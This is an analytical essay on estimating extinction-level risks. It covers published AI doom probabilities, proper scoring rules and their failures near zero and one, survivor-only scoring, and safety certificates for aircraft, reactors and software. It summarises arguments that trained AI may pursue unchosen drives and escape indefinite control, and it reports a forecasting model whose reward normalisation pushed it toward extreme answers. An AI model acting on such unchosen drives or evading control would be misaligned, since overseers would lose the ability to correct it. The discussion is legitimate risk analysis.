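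Humanity dies only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, the probability of destruction is 66%. A forecast of 99.9% requires the four stories to have, on average, about one chance in 4,000 each. The model is a useful test of near-certainty because a pessimist must explain why every story is so unlikely.

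Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replies that one successful story may not be enough. She borrows a distinction between decisive risk, in which a sudden event destroys humanity, and accumulative risk, in which widespread use of AI gradually weakens institutions until a shock brings them down. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Limiting AI's abilities would not remove this risk, because less capable systems could also cause a gradual collapse. If each story has a 50% chance of success, and success still leaves a 10% chance of gradual collapse, the total risk rises from 6% to about 16%.

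Vredenburgh also questions how society would ban the research. Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. She agrees about sudden dangers, but argues that a slowly weakening system may show no sign of trouble until it is too late. She would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. That would raise the probability of existential catastrophe without making extinction more likely.

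### Forecasters near the extremes

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't design their inner workings, so a system ends up with drives that nobody chose. In their view, a superhuman system would pursue those drives with resources that people need to live, and humanity would get no second attempt. They don't claim to know how extinction would happen, but they think many different paths would lead to it, just as a novice can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can be confident of losing.

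This is a good answer to the charge that their forecast relies on many unlikely details. But the comparison assumes that AI is an opponent with incompatible goals, which their critics dispute. They predict extinction but don't say by when.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, reports a figure of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely, because all complex software has faults and a single fault might be fatal. Indefinite control would require what he calls a perpetual safety machine, which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. Like the argument that a persistent hazard makes nuclear war inevitable, this may support near-certainty over an unlimited future, but not by any given date. The figure also leaves only one chance in 10,000 for all the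 ways his argument might be wrong combined.

At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess but says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which in humans is a product of evolution, and that engineers will give AI objectives and limits and make it safe through repeated improvement, as they did with jet engines. The argument about evolution addresses only one motive for seeking power, since a system might also seek it as a means to some other goal. His comparison with nuclear war doesn't by itself imply a small probability. If nuclear war were more likely than not within a century, a 5% chance of doom would still be a lot less likely. The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

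Other well-known estimates are far from both extremes. Axios reports about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", and the article warns that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. It gives no deadline for any of these estimates. The 272 experts in the MIT study gave a similar figure, 21.5%, for catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, but that study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

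### Using the numbers in policy

Hinton says people who give such probabilities, presumably including himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who invented the forecast of an alien landing, think governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that the probability of human extinction from AI can't be estimated from past frequencies, because there are no comparable events, or derived from an established theory like the one astronomers use for asteroids. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody has shown that they have any skill at judging events this rare. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's intuition doesn't meet that standard.

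The surveys and the tournament support much of this. Changing the format shifted the public's median estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands. After months of debate, informed people's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. A policy could easily pass a cost-benefit analysis that used 3% for that risk but fail one that used 0.38%.

The best argument for stating the numbers anyway is that people can agree on words while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers also let other people check whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, for example that her probability of extinction from AI is no higher than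 her probability of extinction from all causes.

Policy still involves judgement when people refuse to give a number. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the expected harm were smaller than the cost of prevention.

Some decisions don't depend on which forecast is right. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, despite the eightfold gap in their forecasts. The weaker claim that the risk deserves more work than it gets is enough to justify allocations like these. The case for banning advanced AI depends much more on the forecast, so supporters of a ban need reasons that would persuade someone who doesn't share theirs.

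## Scoring forecasts near zero and one

Forecasting tournaments test people's judgement by scoring each stated probability against what happened. For probabilities near zero and one, the ranking of forecasters can depend on the scoring formula, and it takes thousands of questions to tell a good forecast from a bad one. A forecast of extinction can't be scored if extinction happens, because nobody would be left to score it.

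### Two proper scores

Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)<sup>2</sup>. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state their true credence. Suppose a forecaster's credence is q. Her expected Brier score is

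q(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)p<sup>2</sup> = (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q).

She controls only (p − q)<sup>2</sup>, which is smallest when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p, (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so this score is also smallest when p = q.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, someone with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p, which they would minimize by answering zero. In a tournament that used this score, people would answer zero or one even when they were uncertain.

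The two proper scores treat small probabilities very differently.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | Almost 1 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

If a rare event happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets almost the same Brier score as one who said one in a million. When the right probability is 1%, saying one in a million raises the expected Brier score by about 0.0001, the same increase as saying 51% when the right probability is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake raises the expected penalty by about 400 times as much as the second.

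### Forecasts of exactly zero

If a forecaster gives an event probability zero and it happens, her logarithmic penalty is infinite, and her average penalty stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward. The same happens if she gives probability one to an event that doesn't occur. Under the Brier score, the penalty for either mistake is only one point.

Organisers can avoid infinite penalties by clipping, which means scoring any forecast below a floor as if it were at the floor. With a floor of 1%, a forecaster whose credence is one in a million gets the same score whether she answers 1%, one in a million or zero. Clipping therefore removes her incentive to report her true credence rather than another number at or below 1%, so readers can't infer her credence from her answer.

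Capping the penalty is worse. Suppose the organisers limit the penalty to 4.6, which is what a 1% forecast receives if the event happens, but leave the score unchanged when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster with a credence of 2% expects a penalty of 0.098 if she reports it honestly and 0.092 if she answers zero. Anyone with a credence below about 2.7% minimises their expected penalty by answering zero, so the cap encourages the forecasts that the logarithmic score was supposed to penalise.

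A similar distortion appeared when Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model to forecast. They gave it 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, with news headlines published before each forecast, and rewarded it by Brier score. After training with a standard method, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts on the test questions below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. It assigned zero probability to events that were merely unlikely, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

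The Brier score is proper, but the training method changed it. The model produced four answers to each question, and the method divided the differences between their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose the right probability is 10% and the model produces just two answers, 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, 0% scores better by 0.01, and if it happens, 0% scores worse by 0.19. The 10% answer scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. After the division, however, the answer that scores better always gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between them. The 0% answer therefore gets +1 nine times in ten, and training pushes the model towards it.

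When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the two extreme ranges, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish. In a larger run with about 100,000 questions, they also penalised gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations. The share of extreme forecasts was then 13.1%, and many that had been close to zero rose. Some events really are unlikely, so a smaller share is not necessarily better. Their best system had a Brier score of 0.190, lower than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but Polymarket's prices scored lower still, at 0.151.

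### How many questions it takes

Calibration is agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check her calibration at 10%, we can collect the occasions on which she said 10% and count how often the event happened. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that rare events, by definition, provide little data for this check.

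Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of one in a million to each of many comparable events, and none happens. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 3,000 such events to reject a true rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and about three million to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million. By comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions on all subjects.

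A single event is much more informative. If the one-in-a-million forecasts were right, the chance of at least one event in 3,000 independent questions would be 0.3%. Forecasters therefore need an enormous record to support a claim to extreme accuracy, even though one event can undermine it.

The choice of score can determine which forecaster does better. Suppose Ann assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to each of 3,000 events, Bob assigns one in a million, and exactly one event happens. Ann's total logarithmic penalty is 9.9 and Bob's is 13.8. The difference is the logarithm of about 50, because the record is about 50 times as likely under Ann's probabilities as under Bob's. But Bob does slightly better on the Brier score, with a total penalty just below 1 against Ann's 1.001. The observed frequency, one in 3,000, is closer to Bob's forecast in percentage points but much closer to Ann's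 in log-odds.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Three thousand questions about whether various countries will enter a world war are closer to one question than to 3,000 independent ones. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number in each related group and r is the correlation within groups. If 3,000 questions come in groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 194. If none of the events occurs, the record then rules out only rates above about 1.5%.

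A broader category includes more cases, but they may be less alike. Goodwin and Wright note that the number of terrorist attacks in the world in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. Pooling also tests only whether the probabilities are right on average. A forecaster might be right to dismiss 2,999 of the events but badly wrong about the remaining one, which could be the most important.

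### Judging forecasters after a disaster

People tend to ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only in cases where a catastrophe occurred rewards bad forecasters, because the best strategy is then to predict catastrophe every time.

An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. In 2015 Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A fair test of such experts would also count the times they gave no warning and no earthquake followed.

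Lerch and colleagues use 10,000 simulated observations to demonstrate the problem. Each observation is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part, another ignores it, and an "extremist" knows it but always forecasts far too high. The table gives each forecaster's average logarithmic penalty.

| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
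| Ideal | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Ignores the predictable part | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This happens when noise makes up much of the variation. When the predictable part is large enough, the ideal forecaster scores best on the extreme cases too. World politics is probably closer to the noisy case, so a person who correctly predicted one crash or war may simply predict them often.

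One remedy is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by examining every occasion when someone forecast 1%. Another is to score forecasts at many thresholds on every occasion and give the high thresholds more weight. Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist again came last under a score of this kind, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the ideal forecaster. But the forecaster who ignored the predictable part scored 0.019, so the score hardly separated good forecasts from mediocre ones.

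Another simulation tested whether scores could distinguish a normal distribution from one with fatter tails. In the far tail, tests with the ordinary logarithmic score did at least as well as tests with weighted scores. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson explains why. When one of two fully specified forecasts is true, the most powerful test compares how likely the whole record is under each, and the difference in logarithmic scores measures this.

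### Tails that no score can identify

A forecaster may give a probability distribution over possible death tolls for a hazard such as an epidemic. The risk of the worst outcomes depends on how quickly the tail of that distribution falls. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can reliably detect when a forecast gets this rate wrong.

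Their proof mixes two distributions. Suppose losses really follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 999,999 in a million and the remaining millionth to a power law in which the probability of a loss above x is 1/(1 + x)<sup>2</sup>. For large enough losses, the power law dominates the mixture, however small its weight. The true probability of a loss above 100 is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, but under the mixture it is about one in ten billion.

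This forecast is too high by a factor of more than 10<sup>33</sup>. Yet by Brehmer and Strokorb's inequality, its expected logarithmic penalty exceeds the true distribution's by at most 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A smaller weight on the power law would shrink the difference further without changing how fast the far tail falls. The result applies to every proper score if the average scores are finite.

How much this matters depends on what people need to know. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often care about less extreme quantities, such as the level that losses exceed 1% of the time, and that scores handle these better. That level may be enough for an insurer, but someone who asks whether an epidemic could kill half of humanity needs to know about the far tail.

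In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking the forecasts' calibration above a high threshold instead. Outcomes should exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the amounts by which they exceed it should also match the forecasts.

Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every large storm will get the sizes of large storms right but their frequency wrong. Another may know the long-run frequency of storms of every size but issue daily forecasts unrelated to the day's weather. Her average frequency will be right, but her forecasts will usually be too mild on dangerous days, when most extreme storms occur.

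Allen and colleagues applied their method to European rainfall, where the records include enough heavy rain to make the comparison. They define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises towards the highest possible value, and any real data set stops well short of that. No pandemic has killed half of humanity, so there are no cases above that threshold and neither check is possible.

### What forecasters got wrong by 2025

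The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 tournament questions that resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

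The logarithmic penalty is 3.8 for the superforecasters' forecast and 2.5 for the experts'. The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is moderate evidence that the experts had the better view of this question. It doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 38 independent events has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

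The surprise was not isolated, however. Language models also did much better than expected on three other tests.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a joint probability of about one in 32,000, and the experts' about one in 500. But all four depended on the general pace of AI progress. If they were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters' joint probability would be 2.3%. The results are therefore weaker evidence than four independent failures would be, but they are still good evidence that both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more so.

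Judging forecasters only on the AI questions because those produced surprises would repeat the mistake of judging them only on disasters. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much from climate technology. For example, median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual figure.

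Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts anything unusual does well in such a period, but it would do badly once an unusual event occurred.

The olympiad result provides little direct evidence about extinction. It counts against any low forecast of AI risk that assumed AI would progress slowly in mathematics. Someone who expected rapid progress but thought engineers could keep capable systems under control has no reason to change that view because of the gold medal.

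### When only survivors keep score

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score forecasts or collect a prize. A forecaster who has credence q in extinction and reports a probability p therefore receives a Brier penalty, p<sup>2</sup>, only if people survive, so her expected penalty is (1 − q)p<sup>2</sup>. For every q below one, this is smallest at p = 0, so even someone who is 90% sure of extinction gets her best expected score by reporting zero.

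Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a consultant who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt. If the firm pays her only after the quarter ends, she has an incentive to report zero, because a bankrupt firm will not pay her. Even if a disaster leaves survivors, the payment for an accurate forecast may be worth too little afterwards to motivate anyone.

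Proper scores normally still work when organisers check only some of the forecasts. If they choose at random which ones to check, every expected penalty shrinks in the same proportion, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Extinction forecasts don't meet this condition because the chance of a check depends on whether extinction occurs.

The record of extinction forecasts is also one-sided, because people can score them only if humanity survives. If the deadline for a 99.99% forecast of extinction passes safely, the forecaster gets a logarithmic penalty of 9.2, while a forecast of one in a million gets almost none. Survivors will therefore always rank the lowest forecast first, whether the danger was negligible or humanity was lucky.

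People could try to replace bets with loans, since a borrower would never have to repay if humanity went extinct. Ignoring interest, someone who gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 3% should accept $100 now in return for repaying $103.09 in 2100 if humanity survives. At 0.38%, the fair repayment is $100.38. Ordinary interest and doubts about who would repay a loan in 2100 would hide the $2.71 difference.

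### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide forecasters into groups and reward each group for how close its median is to another group's. If members expect the other group to be careful and honest, their best guess at its answer may be close to their best guess at the truth.

Lehmann reviews two tests of this method from 2021. In a randomised trial, 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. Those rewarded for matching superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those without an incentive, and almost as accurate as those scored against actual outcomes. But the organisers scored the superforecasters themselves against actual outcomes, and participants may have seen them as a good guide to those outcomes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about two groups of equals who try to predict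 each other.

In the other test, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody could observe what would have happened under policies that governments did not choose, so their agreement can't show that either team was right.

Lehmann also reports a 2025 study of low-probability events, which found that rewarding people for matching a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. This is the most relevant evidence for small risks, although researchers could still check those forecasts against outcomes.

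The method's weakness is that any shared answer earns the full reward, even a wrong one. Suppose everyone privately believes the risk is 3% but expects the others to say 0.4%. Everyone does best to answer 0.4%, and the published median hides what they all think. An expert with unusual knowledge also has a reason to misreport her belief, because other people's forecasts are unlikely to reflect what only she knows. In one experiment with a related method, participants who played repeatedly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people who received a fixed payment were more truthful.

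For extreme risks, organisers must also decide how to measure closeness. If one group answers one in a million and another answers 0.38%, their answers differ by less than 0.4 percentage points but by more than three and a half units in base-10 log-odds. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for such mechanisms is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Evidence from nearer events

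Forecasters can also be scored on events that would come before a catastrophe or make it more likely. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and experts gave it 9%. Others concern nuclear weapons and international health emergencies.

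Such events are useful only if rival views of the final risk give them clearly different probabilities. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if the pessimists are right and a 40% chance if the sceptics are. If it happens, it multiplies the odds in favour of the pessimists by 1.5. Someone who starts with 1% credence in their view would need 12 independent events of this kind to happen before reaching even odds. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive", and the final step from a dangerous technology to extinction has no clear proxy.

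The remaining substitute is to trust the long-run forecasts of people who do well in the short run, but the tournament results so far don't support this. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Short-run and long-run forecasting may need different skills or knowledge. The 38 questions, many of them related, may also measure individual skill too imprecisely to reveal a connection.

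A direct test of long-range forecasting skill takes decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and in which countries had nuclear weapons. Some of the questions could not be fully scored until 2022. The researchers chose these subjects because such changes are slow and have known causes, which gives forecasters a fair chance. Skill at predicting them would be only indirect evidence of skill at judging the risk of human extinction.

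## What a safety certificate can establish

Regulators have to decide whether an airliner or a reactor is safe enough before it has a record against which anyone could score a forecast. They ask the maker for evidence, and a safety certificate states what that evidence supports. In full, it takes the form:

The probability of failure is below b, with confidence c, for use U, over horizon T, under assumptions S.

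Suppose a lift makes 30,000 test trips without failing. Its maker can use the zero-failure bound to certify with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000. The certificate applies to loads like those in the test and might cover the five years before the lift's parts wear out. Its assumptions include independent trips and regular servicing. Saying only that "the lift is safe" leaves out the failure rate, confidence level, use, time horizon and assumptions.

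Leaving the intended use out of a safety claim can lead to an accident. In 1996 engineers flew the Ariane 5 rocket with guidance software from Ariane 4. They had correctly worked out that on Ariane 4 a certain speed reading could never become too large for the space the program gave it. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

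### Targets for aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all publish numerical limits. The table expresses three of these limits as certificates, using the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) and an NRC goal for reactor core damage.

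| | Airliner systems | Reactor safety computer | Reactor core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | About one in a billion per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | At best one in 10,000 per demand | One in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| c | Engineering judgement, no figure | 95% to 99% | Not part of the goal |
| U | Aircraft built, flown and maintained as approved | One system's safety function at one plant | Reactors in general, not single licensing decisions |
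| T | Service life of all aircraft of the type | Each demand | Each year of operation |
| Main assumption | Failures that must combine are independent | Good production and independent checks | The risk model includes the important accidents |

The aviation figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all systems combined. Adding up every hazard to check this limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion hours.

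The limit therefore depends on a guess about how many ways an aircraft's systems can destroy it. If there were 1,000 ways, each as likely as the limit allows, systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the regulators had started with for all causes.

Even if an aircraft type has only 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each limited to one in a billion per flight hour, a large fleet could still have many catastrophes. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit has a 31% chance of occurring at least once. If all 100 were at the limit, we should expect about 38 catastrophes. The FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules, including non-numerical ones, have had an acceptable record.

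One of those rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA allows exceptions only when the failure would also need extremely rare operating conditions, or when it is so physically implausible that the agency can agree it will never happen. A manufacturer also can't rely solely on a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

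American nuclear regulators first considered a stricter limit on core damage than their present goal. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that in 1973 regulatory staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years. In 1980 an advisory committee proposed a goal of one in 10,000 for large-scale fuel melting, with a separate limit on the chance that a melt leads to a large release of radiation. The committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than this, because of sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures.

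Estimating the probability of a fuel melt separately from the probability that a melt leads to a large release helps because the two multiply. If fuel melts once per 10,000 reactor-years and one melt in 100 leads to a large release, large releases happen once per million reactor-years. But the one-in-100 figure has to account for earthquakes that both melt the fuel and crack the containment building.

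The world's nuclear plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, we should expect two cases of core damage. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactors, and the chance of five or more independent cases would be only 5%. But one tsunami caused all the meltdowns at Fukushima. If we count them as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 32%, which is unremarkable. Most of these reactors were never subject to the American goal, so this is a rough check on the industry rather than on the regulator.

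### Evidence beyond testing

Nobody can test an airliner's systems for the billions of hours needed to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure, and multiply the rates of failures that would have to coincide. Butler and Finelli consider this reasonable for electronic parts that wear out or break, provided the parts have separate power supplies and shielding. It is not reasonable for design mistakes, because the same mistake can be in every copy.

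The FAA therefore restricts its numbers to what it calls "statistically controllable" hazards and handles design mistakes differently. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but they may be unable even to list all the states of a complex one, so for complex systems the agency accepts development assurance. The manufacturer shows that it identified every requirement, checked that the requirements were complete and correct, and verified that the design met them. This work has to be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe. It is good evidence of care, but it can't be converted into a failure rate, so the "one in a billion" figure doesn't include the chance of a software mistake.

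Some assumptions concern how people will act. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter software that wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Crews could not do so in time in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Congress later told the agency to make manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

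Nuclear regulators are more willing to accept a numerical failure probability for software, but only up to a limit. Without a strong justification, the ONR limits the claim for a computer-based system to about three failures in ten demands. With the best justification now available, it accepts a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood likewise finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

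The justification has two parts. The builders must show excellent production, which includes following current standards and having people who did not design the system test it. A team independent of the suppliers must then examine the finished software. If a plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions and one is computer-based, the ONR expects the other not to be. It also warns inspectors about operators who multiply together small risk reductions from several low-grade systems, since one software fault may make them all fail.

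In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), eleven organisations from nine countries similarly call for evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the staff. The regulator and the operator have to agree at the start of a project what evidence will count, which makes it harder to choose favourable evidence later.

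Testers can realistically demonstrate a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand. For 95% to 99% confidence, they need about 30,000 to 46,000 demands without a failure. A reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, so testers can simulate centuries of demands in a short time. Butler and Finelli's expected wait of over a million years for a single failure is for a system that receives ten inputs a second. If a system with the same target receives one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. Flight-control software receives inputs frequently, and engineers can do little to reduce the rate.

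### The argument that certainty is impossible

All these certificates leave some probability of failure, and a general argument implies that every certificate must. An assessment examines finitely many cases, but the hazard includes others. Nothing justifies ruling out failure in all of those unexamined cases, so no assessment can make safety certain.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, make a version of this argument about failure modes, the different ways a system can fail. On 18 December 1995, a reactor at the South Texas Project shut down after an electrical fault, and three of its 57 control rods stopped slightly above the bottom of the core. Engineers had timed the rods' fall after the last refuelling and found nothing wrong, but they had timed only the free fall before braking began, and the rods stuck near the end. Nobody had foreseen that fuel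 assemblies would become liable to buckle after spending time in a reactor. The design had enough safety margin for the reactor to shut down anyway.

Wortman and Kee represent engineers' knowledge as a collection of events that grows with each discovery. An undiscovered failure mode lies outside the collection, so calculations based on that knowledge assign it no probability. The collection is sure to be complete only in the limit of infinite time. They argue that at any finite time, nobody can rule out an undiscovered failure mode or quantify its probability.

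Ordinary risk calculations do leave out failures with new causes, but their probability can still be estimated. A method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good does this by counting the causes that have appeared only once. If engineers have recorded 200 failures, and ten of them have a cause that appears nowhere else in the record, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about ten in 200, or 5%. The method works for common failures, but engineers can't use it to predict whether the new cause will be harmless, as in Texas, or catastrophic.

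Wortman and Kee also hold that quantitative risk analysis always gives optimistic results. Leaving out a failure mode makes the total too low if everything else is accurate. But analysts often make cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as treating every failure of a part as the worst kind, which may make the total too high.

The claim about unexamined cases is stronger for AI. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that nobody can list the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, so analysts don't know what to assign probabilities to. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They base this proposal on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over a particular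 street corner in Atlanta.

A list of possible causes will always be incomplete, but a forecast doesn't always need one. "More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years" defines a catastrophe by its result, so it includes causes nobody has imagined. People can give it a probability and argue about it, but they need to imagine the causes before they can design a safeguard or test whether it works.

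### Covering every case with finite work

The argument fails for some systems because a finite amount of work can cover every case. A circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all in a moment.

Trying every case soon becomes impractical. There are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and testing a trillion pairs a second would take about ten billion billion years. But a proof can cover every case, because binary addition works column by column. In each column the circuit adds two digits and a carry from the column before, each of which is 0 or 1, so an engineer has only eight cases to check. If one column gives the right digit and passes on the right carry, the next column starts correctly, and so does every column after it. The eight checks and this step from one column to the next prove the design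 correct for numbers of any length, and so for infinitely many cases.

Examining finitely many cases can rule out failure in the others if something connects them. The column-by-column structure of addition provides such a connection, so the claim that nothing justifies ruling out failure in the unexamined cases is not true in general.

Mathematical proof can find faults that tests miss. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because a table inside it lacked a few entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, testers would need about 27 billion random divisions to have a 95% chance of finding it. Intel later used proof much more widely to check its arithmetic circuits.

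Physical laws also cover infinitely many cases at once. An engineer doesn't need to examine every proposed perpetual-motion machine to know that none will work. But this conclusion holds only if the law is true and applies to the machine in question. Physical law therefore gives certainty under assumptions S, and people's confidence in S comes from evidence.

### From the proof to the world

A proof about a machine also gives certainty under assumptions. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level. Each minute it removes half of any deviation from the target, while the flow in and out adds or removes at most 1 cm. If the deviation is now x and the change from the flow is d, the deviation a minute later is x/2 + d. If x is between −2 and 2, then x/2 is between −1 and 1, and adding d gives another number between −2 and 2. A tank that starts within 2 cm of its target therefore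 stays within 2 cm forever, and it never overflows if its rim is 2 cm above the target.

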